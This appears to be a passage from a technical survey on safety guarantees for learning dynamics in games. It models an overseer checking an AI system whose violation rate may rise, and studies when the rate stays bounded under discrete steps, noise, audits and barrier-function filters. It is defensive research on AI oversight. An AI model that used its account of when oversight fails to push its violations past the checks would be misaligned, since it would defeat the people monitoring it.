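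### Learning in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions has a conserved quantity when the players follow the regularised leader in continuous time. For the replicator rule the quantity is

G = −Σ x*ₐ ln xₐ

The sum runs over all actions a of all players, xₐ is the current probability of action a, and x*ₐ is its probability at the equilibrium. G is smallest at the equilibrium and grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero.

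The oversight game fits this result once its payoffs are adjusted. Dividing the overseer's payoffs by 5 and the AI system's by 4, then adding to each player's payoffs suitable amounts that depend only on the other player's choice, gives a zero-sum game. The added amounts don't affect learning, because a learner compares its own actions against the same choice by the other player. The division changes the learning speeds, which the theorem accounts for by weighting the players' parts of G. With weights of 4 and 5, G equals −ln H.

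In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If p and q are the probabilities of heads, p(1−p)q(1−q) stays constant during learning. From a start at p = q = 0.6, each player's probability of heads therefore stays between 36 and 64 per cent. In larger games, a cruder bound needs only the starting value G₀ and the equilibrium. Each term of G is positive or zero, so the probability of action a never falls below exp(−G₀/x*ₐ). For the same start in Matching Pennies, this bound is 5.8 per cent, far below the true minimum of 36 per cent.

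The result also covers networks in which each linked pair of players plays its own zero-sum game. If no equilibrium uses every action, G falls over time instead of staying constant, and the level argument still applies.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues use G and the preservation of volume to prove that learning is Poincaré recurrent: almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start, infinitely often. Almost every path that passes through the interior of the unsafe set will therefore return to it, as on the loops of the oversight game. Recurrence doesn't imply that a path visits every state with the same G. With two players and two actions each, the states with the same G form a single loop, which makes the test exact. With more actions or players, they form a much larger set, and the test may reject starts that are safe.

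### Potential games

Some games have a potential, a single function that rises whenever any player improves its own payoff by changing its strategy alone. In an exact potential game, the function changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Under the replicator rule, each player then adds to the potential at a rate equal to the variance of its payoffs across its actions. Variance is never negative, so the potential never falls, and the states where it exceeds a given level form an invariant set.

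As an example, take two robots that often meet in a corridor. Each learns whether to keep right, with probabilities p and q. Both earn 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, point out that in a coordination game like this one, the potential is the payoff that the players share. Here that payoff is the probability of passing, which is 1 − m, where the collision rate m is p(1−q) + q(1−p). The replicator rule gives dp/dt = p(1−p)(2q−1) and dq/dt = q(1−q)(2p−1), and therefore

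dm/dt = −p(1−p)(2q−1)² − q(1−q)(2p−1)²

The collision rate never rises. If the robots start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, they collide in 26 per cent of meetings at first, and the rate stays at or below that level.

The collision rate can't rise under the replicator rule, or under any other rule that moves each robot continuously and only towards the side with the higher current payoff. The robots may learn at different speeds, pause, or use different formulas. But if both can switch sides abruptly and at the same moment, they can collide forever. The result for H is less general, because H is constant only for one particular rule and one set of payoffs.

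A game with a cycle of improving changes has no potential. The oversight game has a cycle of four such changes, and a potential would have to rise at each one yet return to its starting value at the end, which is impossible.

A potential can also rule out only those harmful states that its levels separate from the starting states. Suppose the building's fire doors open on the right, so the robots must not end up keeping left. The potential is 1 at both conventions. Every level that encloses the right-hand convention also encloses states near the left-hand one, so the potential alone can't exclude those states.

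### Certificates computed from the payoffs

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for whether learning from a given start will reach a particular strict pure equilibrium of a two-player game. In such an equilibrium, each player uses a single action and would do worse by switching to another. The test also gives constraints on the path learning takes.

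The target actions are the ones played at the equilibrium. Each player has one log-ratio per alternative action, which is the logarithm of the target action's probability divided by the alternative's. X is the smallest log-ratio for one player, and Y is the smallest for the other. The growth rate of X depends on how much higher the target action's payoff is than the alternatives', which depends on the other player's strategy. Hirota takes the worst case over all opponent strategies compatible with Y, which gives a lower bound F(Y) on the growth rate of X. The function G(X), unrelated to the G of zero-sum games, is the corresponding lower bound on the growth rate of Y.

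F and G are negative when the other player rarely uses its target action and positive when it uses that action often enough. The certificate E is the sum of two areas. The first lies between |F| and the horizontal axis, from the point where F turns positive to the current Y. The second is defined the same way for |G| and X. An area counts as negative if Y or X has not reached the point where its function turns positive. If E starts above zero, it never falls, so the states with E above zero form an invariant set. From any of these states, both players converge to their target actions.

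The corridor shows how the areas trade off. Let the robots earn 2 when both keep right, 1 when both keep left and 0 when they collide. Keeping right is then worthwhile for one robot once the other does so more than a third of the time. While p is below 1/3 and q above it, the certificate works out as

E = ln[p(1−p)² / (q(1−q)²)]

At p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, E is ln(0.081/0.032) = 0.93, so both robots end up keeping right. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, E is −0.17, and both end up keeping left. Hirota proves that the sign of E always determines the outcome in two-action games with two such conventions, because the expression inside the logarithm is constant along the path while one robot is short of its turning point. Panageas and Piliouras had found a similar conserved quantity for the Stag Hunt, a game with the same structure.

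E also limits which states the path can pass through. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the second robot at first moves in the wrong direction, lowering q, because the first robot nearly always keeps left. E stays at or above 0.93 until p reaches 1/3. The first robot's area is then zero, so the second robot's area is at least 0.93, which means q is at least 0.71. Both probabilities rise from then on. If the unsafe set is every state in which the second robot keeps right less than 70 per cent of the time, the path never enters it.

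The method also works where no potential exists. Hirota adds a fourth action, coordination, to rock-paper-scissors. Two players who both coordinate earn 2 each, and if only one coordinates, both earn nothing. In one example, the row player starts by coordinating with probability 0.10 and the column player with probability 0.96. Coordination is the column player's worst action at that moment, so the column player begins to coordinate less. But E is 1.18, and both players converge to coordination. Hirota's proof also implies that the column player's probability of coordinating never drops below about 0.75. In the same game, coordination dies out if both players start by coordinating less than a third of the time and spread the rest evenly over rock, paper and scissors.

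Hirota drew 100 random games for each number of actions, and 2,000 starts per game, to find out how many starts the certificate covers. A start counts in the last column if at least one of 16 weightings of the alternative actions certifies it.

| Actions per player | Starts that reach the target | Certified by E | Certified with 16 weightings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
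| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

None of the million starts contradicted the certificate, but with six actions it covers almost none of the starts that reach the target. This is because F and G are based on the worst mixture of alternatives, which is further from the real one when there are more actions. The certificate is more useful during learning. Every path that reaches the target eventually enters the certified region, and in games with four to six actions the median entry time was about 70 per cent of that for a simple invariant box. With the 16 weightings it was about 40 per cent. An operator who knows the payoffs and can see the learners' current strategies could get a guarantee for the rest of the path well before the learners settle.

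The certificate does not cover the oversight game, because that game's only equilibrium is mixed. More generally, the certificate applies to harms that consist of moving away from a known good convention.

### Rewards designed around a function

In all these cases, the analyst was given a game and looked for a function. Martins, Certório and La (2023), in *Epidemic population games and evolutionary dynamics*, instead choose a function that would bound an epidemic and then design rewards that keep the function from increasing.

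In their model, each member of a large population uses one of several strategies, such as wearing a mask or getting vaccinated. Strategy i has a transmission rate βᵢ and a cost, and safer strategies cost more. Let B be the average transmission rate, I the infectious share of the population and R the share that has recovered and is immune. Then

dI/dt = (B(1 − I − R) − σ)I
dR/dt = γI − ωR

Here γ is the recovery rate, ω is the rate at which immunity wanes, and σ is γ plus a very small birth rate. If B stayed fixed, infections would settle at Î = η(1 − σ/B), where η = ω/(ω + γ).

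From time to time, people switch towards strategies with higher rewards after costs. A planner pays a reward of qβᵢ plus a constant for strategy i. Lowering q reduces the rewards of risky strategies the most, so people shift to safer ones. The planner's long-run budget determines the lowest transmission rate β* it can sustain. The planner aims to bring B to β* without a large wave of infections on the way.

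The Lyapunov function L is the sum of two parts. The first, S, measures how far the population is from the best response to the current rewards. The second describes the epidemic, which Park, Certorio and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics*, write as

W = (i − î) + î ln(î/i) + (j − ĵ)²/(2γ) + (υ²/2)(B − β*)²

In this formula i = B·I and j = B·R, and î and ĵ are the values at which i and j would settle for the current B. The planner chooses the number υ. W is zero only if the epidemic is at rest at the target.

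When people change strategies, B changes, which can raise W. Changing q also affects S, by at most the product of the rates of change of q and B. The planner therefore sets dq/dt to minus the slope of W with respect to B, with I and R held fixed. The two effects then cancel, leaving only terms that lower L. The planner doesn't need to know how fast people switch.

Since S is never negative, W can't exceed the starting value of L. The infection bound is the largest I compatible with that limit, which standard software finds quickly. In the worked example, the infectious period is 10 days, immunity lasts 200 days, and the two strategies have transmission rates of 0.15 and 0.19. Everyone starts on the safer strategy, with 1.60 per cent of the population infectious, but the planner can no longer afford to support it for all. The new target is β* = 0.17, with 1.96 per cent infectious. Only the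 last term of L is non-zero at the start, so L equals (υ²/2)(0.15 − 0.17)². For υ = 0.806, the largest compatible infection level occurs at B ≈ 0.179 and is 1.344 times the target level, so infections never exceed 2.63 per cent of the population.

A smaller υ tightens the bound but slows convergence, so the planner pays the higher costs for longer. In this example, the bound never falls below 1.15 times the target. In simulations with υ of 2 or more, infections could rise well above the limit. Martins and colleagues suggest choosing the largest υ that satisfies the limit.

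The same bound holds for a family of learning rules. For example, it covers people who compare their own strategy with an alternative and are never less likely to switch when the alternative's advantage is larger. This breadth is useful for human learners, because nobody knows their exact rule. But the family excludes imitation rules such as the replicator rule, so the guarantee wouldn't carry over to the learners in the oversight game. *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022) combines an epidemic with replicator learning and no planner. In one of its examples, a sixth of the population is infected at a stable equilibrium, but the path towards it oscillates strongly. The stability proof is local and doesn't bound the peaks.

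Park and colleagues extend the design to people who misjudge rewards at random. Under the logit rule, for example, people choose each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/μ), where μ is the amount of noise. They also let the planner adjust q at a speed κ. The starting level of the function becomes S/κ + W, so a larger κ gives a tighter bound on infections. In their simulations, a larger κ reduced peak infections but raised spending along the way. The same function also bounds spending at every moment.

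With noisy choices, the planner has to know μ to compute the bounds. Park and colleagues estimate it through surveys. In a simulation, the planner asks 1,000 people every 30 days which strategy they would choose for a given reward. Estimating μ with 95 per cent confidence takes 8,000 answers, which the planner has by day 240. If it then jumps to the best rewards for its budget, infections overshoot. If it changes the rewards gradually, so that the function stays below a level that corresponds to 15 per cent above target, the overshoot is smaller. The gradual change sometimes requires negative rewards, which are fines.

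All of these tests simulated very large, well-mixed populations. *Epidemic Population Games With Nonnegligible Disease Death Rate* (Certório, Martins and La, 2022) adapts the design to diseases that kill a noticeable share of the population. *Incentive Designs for Learning Agents to Stabilize Coupled Exogenous Systems* (Certório, Martins and colleagues, 2024) extends it to other systems that a learning population influences, such as predators and their prey.

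### Finding a function and checking it

People find these functions by hand when the game has structure they can exploit. A potential comes from the payoff table, G from the equilibrium, and H from separating the variables. They then check the function by differentiating it along the learning rule and finding the sign of the derivative, on paper or with computer algebra. Hirota's certificate reduces to exact arithmetic, with no rounding, when the payoffs and starting probabilities are fractions. In the game with rock, paper, scissors and coordination, e^(2E) is exactly 4413675765625/417942208512, which is more than 1, so E is positive.

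If the learning rule is polynomial, a computer can search for V. The analyst fixes a degree for V, leaves its coefficients unknown and requires that −dV/dt never be negative. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general, so the analyst instead imposes the stronger condition that −dV/dt be a sum of squares of polynomials. That turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle well at moderate size. In the two-player game with fourth powers from the previous section, V = ψ² + θ² gives −dV/dt = 8ψ⁴ + 8θ⁴, which is a sum of squares. For a guarantee that holds only in a region, the analyst adds terms that relax the requirement outside it.

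Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their output is only a candidate. To get a proof, the analyst replaces the coefficients with nearby fractions and checks the sum of squares exactly. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable V exists, because some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares and V may need a higher degree. For example, paths in the oversight game are closed loops, so a function that never rises along them must be constant on each loop. The lowest-degree nonconstant polynomial with this property is H, which has degree nine, so a search up to degree eight would find only constants.

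When the learning rule isn't polynomial or has many dimensions, researchers can train a neural network as V. The training penalises the network at sampled states where V rises, and at unsafe states where V is too low. Good results on samples don't prove that V works throughout the region, for the same reason that evenly spaced samples didn't prove the traffic box safe. A separate program therefore has to check every state in the region, either by bounding how fast dV/dt changes between samples or by using a solver to search for a state where V rises. Any state the solver finds is added to the training data, and the process repeats until the solver finds none or reaches the limit on computation.

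This procedure works only if the condition holds with some margin, and in the original oversight game there is none. A network that approximates −ln H almost perfectly will still vary slightly along most loops, so V rises somewhere on them and the solver rejects it. With the pull of strength k, −ln H falls at a rate of at least about 1.5k all along the edge of the certified oval. A network passes the check there if the error in its rate of change along the path is smaller than that.

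## Finite steps and random noise

The certificate from the previous section can fail when a computer runs the algorithm in discrete steps. In the oversight game, the product H = x(1−x)³y(1−y)⁴ stays constant only under smooth motion. Each step of exponential weights lowers H slightly, and these losses add up.

### Why every step moves outward

Let V = −ln H, which is lowest at the equilibrium. In terms of the log-odds u of a check and w of a violation,

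V = 4 ln(1+e^u) − u + 5 ln(1+e^w) − w

The slope of V is 4x−1 in the direction of u and 5y−1 in the direction of w. One step of exponential weights changes u by η(5y−1) and w by η(1−4x). Multiplying each change by the matching slope and adding gives zero, so the step is tangent to the oval contour line where it starts. V is also convex, so its graph lies above each of its tangent planes. The step therefore ends outside the oval, at a higher V, unless the learners are at the equilibrium and don't move.

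The previous section certified the start x = 0.5, y = 0.1 as safe. V is 5.4966 there, and a violation rate of 0.5 becomes reachable when V is 5.7151. The smooth path from this start peaks at y = 0.46 in every round. With η = 0.1, the algorithm's first step raises V to 5.5001, and its path first peaks at about y = 0.496, after about 70 steps. V passes 5.7151 about three steps later, and the next peak is in the unsafe set, so a simulation of only the first round would miss the violation.

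Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions. They measure distance from equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. In the oversight game, V minus its minimum is four times this divergence for the overseer plus five times that for the AI system. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proves that for any constant step up to 1/4, with payoffs between −1 and 1, play that starts away from equilibrium approaches the edges and returns to any region clear of them only a finite number of times.

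After rescaling, the oversight game meets Cheung's conditions for every step size η up to 0.125. Since the learners keep circling, the peaks in y approach 1. A smaller step only delays this, because the rise in V is proportional to η² per step and a round takes roughly 1/η times as many steps, which makes the rise per round proportional to η. No constant step size guarantees safety forever, although the smooth process is always safe.

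### A budget for the steps

A designer can still limit the total drift. V curves most strongly where x or y is 0.5, and its second derivative is at most 1 in u and 1.25 in w. One step changes u by at most 4η and w by at most 3η. By Taylor's theorem the rise in V is at most

½(1 × 16 + 1.25 × 9)η² ≈ 13.6η²

From x = 0.5, y = 0.1, V can rise by 0.2185 before the path can reach the unsafe set. The path therefore stays safe as long as the squared step sizes sum to less than 0.2185/13.6, or about 0.016. Both learners must use the same η at each step, because otherwise the step is not along the tangent.

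Staying safe within this budget takes many small steps. One round of the smooth path from this start takes about 9 units of learning time, which is the sum of the step sizes. With a constant step, one round within the budget takes about 5,000 steps of size 0.0018, compared with roughly 90 steps of size 0.1. Ten rounds need about 500,000 steps, since the number of steps grows with the square of the learning time.

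If learning never stops, the steps have to shrink. Steps proportional to 1/√t shrink too slowly, because the sum of their squares grows without limit. Bailey and Piliouras find that play also moves away from equilibrium under some decreasing step sizes, which Cheung describes as mildly decreasing. Steps proportional to 1/t keep the sum of squares within the limit, but the first round would take about 10³⁹ steps. With steps proportional to t^(−0.6), the first round takes about 38,000 steps, and the guarantee still lasts for ever.

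The factor 13.6 covers states that a safe path never visits. While V is below 5.7151, y is at most 0.5 and x lies between 0.046 and 0.59. These bounds reduce the factor to 2.3 and raise the budget to 0.095, so one round takes about 850 steps.

As described in the previous sections, a pull towards the equilibrium removes the need for a budget. At strength 0.2 and η = 0.05, the pull lowers V by at least about 0.015 per step at the edge of the certified oval, while the curvature raises V by less than 0.01. The oval is therefore invariant at a constant step size.

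### Alternating and optimistic updates

Other remedies change how the learners take turns or what they respond to. In an alternating scheme, the overseer updates first and the AI system then responds to the new checking rate. Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, show that alternating steps nearly conserve a slightly different function. In the oversight game it is

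V + (η/2)(4x − 1)(5y − 1)

The η² terms cancel, leaving at most 3.1η³ per step. The table compares the two schemes from x = 0.5, y = 0.1, using the worst-case factors 13.6 and 3.1.

| Rounds guaranteed safe | Both update at once | Overseer first, then AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 steps of 0.0018 | 100 steps of 0.09 |
| 10 | 500,000 steps of 0.00018 | 3,200 steps of 0.028 |

Even so, the bound for alternating steps grows with the number of steps, so the guarantee does not last indefinitely. Wibisono and colleagues conjecture, with numerical evidence, that paths stay bounded forever in a special case. In *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent*, Katona, Wang and Wibisono (2024) look for a function that alternating steps conserve exactly. They write it as an infinite series in powers of η, but nobody knows whether the series converges in general.

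*Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient steps exactly conserve a perturbed version of the energy, which gives a permanent guarantee when strategies can be any real numbers. This result doesn't cover the oversight game, where probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. For strategies with such limits, *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that the average of play converges at a rate of 1/T, but this gives no information about peaks. Alternation also doesn't help every learning rule. In *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), the energy keeps growing under alternating fictitious play in Matching Pennies.

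Optimistic learners respond to a forecast equal to twice the latest payoff minus the one before. If a payoff has just risen from 1 to 1.2, the learner acts as if it were 1.4. To leading order, this turns the rise in V into a fall of the same size. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, prove that the energy falls at every step after the first in two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium that uses all actions. The first step is an ordinary update because there is no earlier payoff to compare with. If V is still low enough after that step, the guarantee holds for unlimited time.

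The proof requires both players to learn at the same speed and to take small steps, at most 1/252 for a payoff matrix of norm 1. In the oversight game the speeds differ by a factor of 5/4, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the leading-order calculation does.

The paper's title refers to slow convergence, which matters little for path guarantees because they only require that V doesn't rise. The energy falls in proportion to the variance of each player's payoffs under its current strategy, and this variance is close to zero when a player is almost certain to play one action. For any number of steps, Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct a game with two actions per player in which play stays far from equilibrium for that many steps. A greater concern is that optimistic learners need exact payoffs for all their actions.

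### When the payoffs are random

Real learners rarely observe exact payoffs. An overseer sees only whether a violation happened, not its probability y. Suppose the overseer raises u by 4η after a violation and lowers it by η otherwise, while the AI system lowers w by 3η after a check and raises it by η otherwise. The average step is the same as before. But with η = 0.1, a run of 22 unchecked steps takes y from 0.1 to just above 0.5. Such a run is unlikely, but it can happen from the starting point that the smooth analysis certified.

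If the errors follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value, a single step can end anywhere, so no bounded set is invariant. If the chance of leaving a set is at least p at every step, the chance of still being inside after T steps is at most (1−p)^T. This bound tends to zero as T grows, so leaving is certain over unlimited time. For p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 5 per cent after three million steps.

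Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, study learners who respond to sampled actions with a fixed step size, in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action with a rational probability. The share of time that play spends in any region away from the edges goes to zero with probability one. In their simulation of Matching Pennies with a learning rate of 0.1, play started at the equilibrium, where it would have stayed without randomness, and moved to the edges within 3,000 steps. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, find that under continual random shocks of any size, every player in any game comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time.

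### Bounding the chance of an unsafe path

With noise like this, designers can aim for a small probability of reaching the unsafe set. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) proves upper bounds on this probability without computing which states the system can reach. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is low at the permitted starts and high on the unsafe set. If the function's expected value never rises from one moment to the next, the bound holds for unlimited time. Later work allows a small rise c per step, but the bound then covers only a limited time. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives such a bound for systems that move in steps.

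Let W be a non-negative function with starting value W₀. Suppose that wherever W is below a level λ, its expected value rises by at most c in the next step. Then

chance that W reaches λ within T steps ≤ (W₀ + cT)/λ

To prove the bound, we stop the process when W reaches λ or after T steps, whichever comes first. The expected value of W at that moment is at most W₀ + cT, since each step adds at most c on average. W is never negative, so the expected value is also at least λ times the chance that W reached λ. Dividing by λ gives the bound.

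For the oversight game with sampled actions, let W be V minus its minimum, 4.7514. The unsafe set comes within reach at λ = 5.7151 − 4.7514 = 0.9637. The average step still runs along the tangent, so only the curvature contributes to c. The expected square of the change in u is (1+15y)η², which is at most 8.5η² while y is at most 0.5. For w it is (1+8x)η², at most 5.74η². Therefore

c = ½(8.5 + 1.25 × 5.74)η² ≈ 7.8η²

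If η = 0.001 and learning starts at the equilibrium, W₀ is zero and c is 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. The chance that the violation rate becomes unsafe within 10,000 steps, slightly more than one round, is then at most 0.078/0.9637, or about 8 per cent.

If the designer runs 100 such systems, the expected number that become unsafe within 10,000 steps is at most about eight. The bound doesn't identify which ones in advance, and it doesn't limit how high the violation rate goes in those runs or how long it stays there. The bound also weakens with time, rising to 81 per cent after 100,000 steps. From about 123,000 steps it exceeds 100 per cent and gives no information, though the true chance of becoming unsafe by then may be much lower.

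The result also depends on the chosen function. From x = 0.5, y = 0.1, W₀ is already 0.745, so the bound can't fall below 77 per cent however small the steps are. The exponential e^(sW), for a positive number s, can do much better. Its expected value grows by at most a factor of e^((13.6s + 10.4s²)η²) per step, where 10.4s² accounts for the random part of the change in W. The same stopping argument gives

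chance ≤ e^(s(W₀ − λ) + (13.6s + 10.4s²)η²T)

The table uses the best s in each case. All rows cover the same learning time.

| η | Steps | Start at equilibrium: W | Start at equilibrium: e^(sW) | Start at x = 0.5, y = 0.1: W | Start at x = 0.5, y = 0.1: e^(sW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 8% | 19% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.8% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 78% | 36% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 10⁻⁹⁷ | 77% | 0.001% |

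Neither function is always better. In the tests in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019), polynomial functions gave tighter bounds than an earlier method based on exponentials.

In the original form of the certificate, a bound for unlimited time requires c = 0. According to *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), this presupposes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. In the oversight game the noise persists because checks and violations still happen at random at the equilibrium, and V rises there by about 2.7η² per step on average. If the steps shrink so that their squares add up to 0.01, the total expected rise in V is at most 0.078, and the 8 per cent bound for runs that start at the equilibrium holds for ever.

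These bounds cover random errors that average out. A persistent error is more harmful, because its effect is proportional to η rather than η². Suppose the overseer always overestimates the advantage of checking by 0.01. With η = 0.001, this can raise c by as much as 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, an increase nearly twice as large as c's previous value, and the bound for 10,000 steps rises from 8 to about 22 per cent.

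## Control barrier functions: correcting learners before they leave the safe set

A pull towards the equilibrium changes the learning rule at every joint state, including the many where the learners are in no danger. A control barrier function lets a designer correct the learners only when they approach the unsafe set too fast. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* for cars that hold a set speed but must also keep their distance from the car ahead.

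### A limit on the speed of approach

Let h be a function of the joint state that is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. By Nagumo's theorem, the safe set is invariant if h never falls at states where it equals zero. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere. Under such a rule, a car could never get closer to the car ahead than it already is, however large the gap. Ames and colleagues replaced this with

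dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. The margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With α = 1, it may fall at a rate of 0.4 when it is 0.4, and at a rate of 0.01 when it is 0.01. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If an error does push the state outside the safe set, h is negative, so the condition requires it to rise, and the state returns towards the set.

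The right-hand side can also be −α(h), for any increasing function α that is zero at zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) shows that if some controller keeps a closed, bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h is not zero on the set's boundary, then h satisfies the condition for some such α.

Suppose the designer controls a quantity a, and dh/dt = p + b·a. Here p is the rate at which h would change without intervention, and b is the effect of each unit of a. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some admissible a satisfies the condition. Given a proposed value a₀ from any source, the designer's program solves a small optimisation problem:

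minimise |a − a₀|² subject to p + b·a ≥ −αh

If a₀ satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the program shifts it in the direction of b until the condition just holds.

A control barrier function can serve as a safety filter, which lets a system act freely until an action would make later safety impossible, and then replaces that action. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) puts such a filter between a racing car and an arbitrary control algorithm. Filters have to look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, actions that break no safety constraint now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. Barrier functions are one way to do this. Other filters keep a backup manoeuvre ready, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods by the states in which each lets the original controller act unchanged.

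Ames and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a rebuilt Segway, which falls over without constant balancing. The filter had to keep it within 15 degrees of upright with motors limited to 15 volts. Solving the filter's optimisation problem took 0.4 milliseconds on average on a small onboard computer. When the researchers had the controller command larger tilts, the Segway stayed within the limit with the filter and exceeded it without. It also stayed upright after a kick that toppled it without the filter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies barrier functions to an F-16 test aircraft.

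### Topping up the overseer's checks

In the oversight game, the violation rate y must stay at or below 0.5, so the natural choice is h = 0.5 − y. Suppose an independent team can audit cases that the overseer has left unchecked. If the overseer checks with probability x and the team audits a share a of the remaining cases, the total probability of a check is

c = x + (1−x)a

The AI system responds to checks whoever makes them, so dy/dt = y(1−y)(1−4c). The barrier condition becomes

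y(1−y)(1−4c) ≤ α(0.5−y)

and solving for c gives the least total checking that satisfies it:

c ≥ ¼[1 − α(0.5−y)/(y(1−y))]

| Violation rate y | Least total checking, α = 1 | Least total checking, α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 14.6% | 0 |
| 0.45 | 19.9% | 0 |
| 0.48 | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Setting α = 0 gives the old requirement that h never fall, and the total would then have to be 25 per cent at every violation rate, even when there are almost no violations. With α = 1, the team doesn't have to do anything until y passes about 0.29.

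If an overseer checks 5 per cent of cases when y is 0.4, the shortfall is 9.6 percentage points. The team audits only the 95 per cent of cases that the overseer doesn't check, so it must audit about 10 per cent of those to make up the shortfall. If the overseer already checks 15 per cent, the team doesn't need to audit any.

Without audits, the path that starts at x = 0.7, y = 0.1 leads to a violation rate of 0.63. With the filter at α = 1, audits begin when y reaches about 0.30, last for about 2.5 units of learning time, and cover at most about 14 per cent of unchecked cases. During that time the overseer learns to check more because the violation rate is rising, and y peaks at about 0.48.

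The audits also reduce later danger. While they run, y is above 0.2 and total checking exceeds the overseer's own, so the product H from the section on Lyapunov functions rises. The path therefore moves closer to the equilibrium, and over later rounds it approaches a loop on which y peaks at about 0.43 and the team no longer has to act.

### What the designer has to know

The barrier condition does not depend on the overseer's learning rule, because h depends only on y. Its derivative dh/dt therefore depends on how often the overseer checks now, not on how that rate is changing. The overseer may learn quickly, slowly or by some unknown rule, or may stop checking and rely on the audit team. The most audits are needed when the overseer stops checking, but a team that can audit a quarter of all cases is always enough. For a human learner, this response bound is much wider than those of the earlier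 methods, since H and the box both required the overseer to follow a particular formula.

Safety at every moment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If the overseer stays at 5 per cent for ever, y rises towards 0.5 and remains there, with audits on 21 per cent of unchecked cases. The filter creates this resting point at the edge of the safe set. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) studies this side effect in control systems.

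The condition depends on the AI system's learning rule, or at least on an upper limit on how fast y can rise for a given amount of checking. The team also has to know x and y. If the AI system loses 2 for a caught violation when the designer assumed 3, the team will audit too little, and y can pass 0.5. But if the team keeps applying the formula outside the safe set, where it requires an audit rate above 25 per cent, y can't rise above about 0.58. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that, under disturbances, a somewhat larger set than the intended one stays invariant. To keep y below 0.5 despite the error, the designer can set h = 0.4 − y instead.

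A larger α makes the overshoot smaller. With α = 5, the same error takes y only to about 0.52, and the team doesn't start work until y reaches 0.45. But the learners must then take smaller steps. Under exponential weights with exact payoffs, the audit formula keeps y at or below 0.5 for step sizes η up to 0.88 if α is 1, but only up to about 0.2 if α is 5. Unlike the step budget of the previous section, these limits don't tighten as learning goes on.

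Random payoffs change the method more. If the AI system learns from individual cases, as in the previous section, with η = 0.1, one unchecked case takes y past 0.5 whenever y is above 0.475. An audit rate of 25 per cent leaves a 75 per cent chance of this. To rule it out, someone has to check every case while y is above 0.475. One check undoes the effect of three unchecked cases, so this takes at most about one check in four over time. The team does the same amount of checking as before, but has to do it when y is above 0.475 instead of at random.

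### Filtering the update instead of the action

Audits change what the AI system experiences but not its learning rule. A designer who runs the training can instead limit the updates directly. At x = 0.05 and y = 0.4, the replicator rule would raise y at a rate of 0.192. The barrier condition with α = 1 allows at most 0.1, so the training program can cut the update to 0.1. If the overseer's learning depends only on y, the joint state then follows the same path as with audits, but no audits are needed. An outside auditor usually can't use this method because it requires changing the training updates.

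When the learner is a robot or a software agent, a filter on actions keeps it safe while it explores, but the learned policy may be unsafe if an operator removes the filter after training. A filter on updates keeps every intermediate policy within the constraint, so the operator can stop training at any point and use the current policy.

Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, worked this out for a single learner that minimises a function f subject to a constraint g(z) ≤ 0. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction −∇f. Their safe gradient flow moves in the direction ξ that is closest to −∇f among those satisfying

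∇g · ξ ≤ −αg

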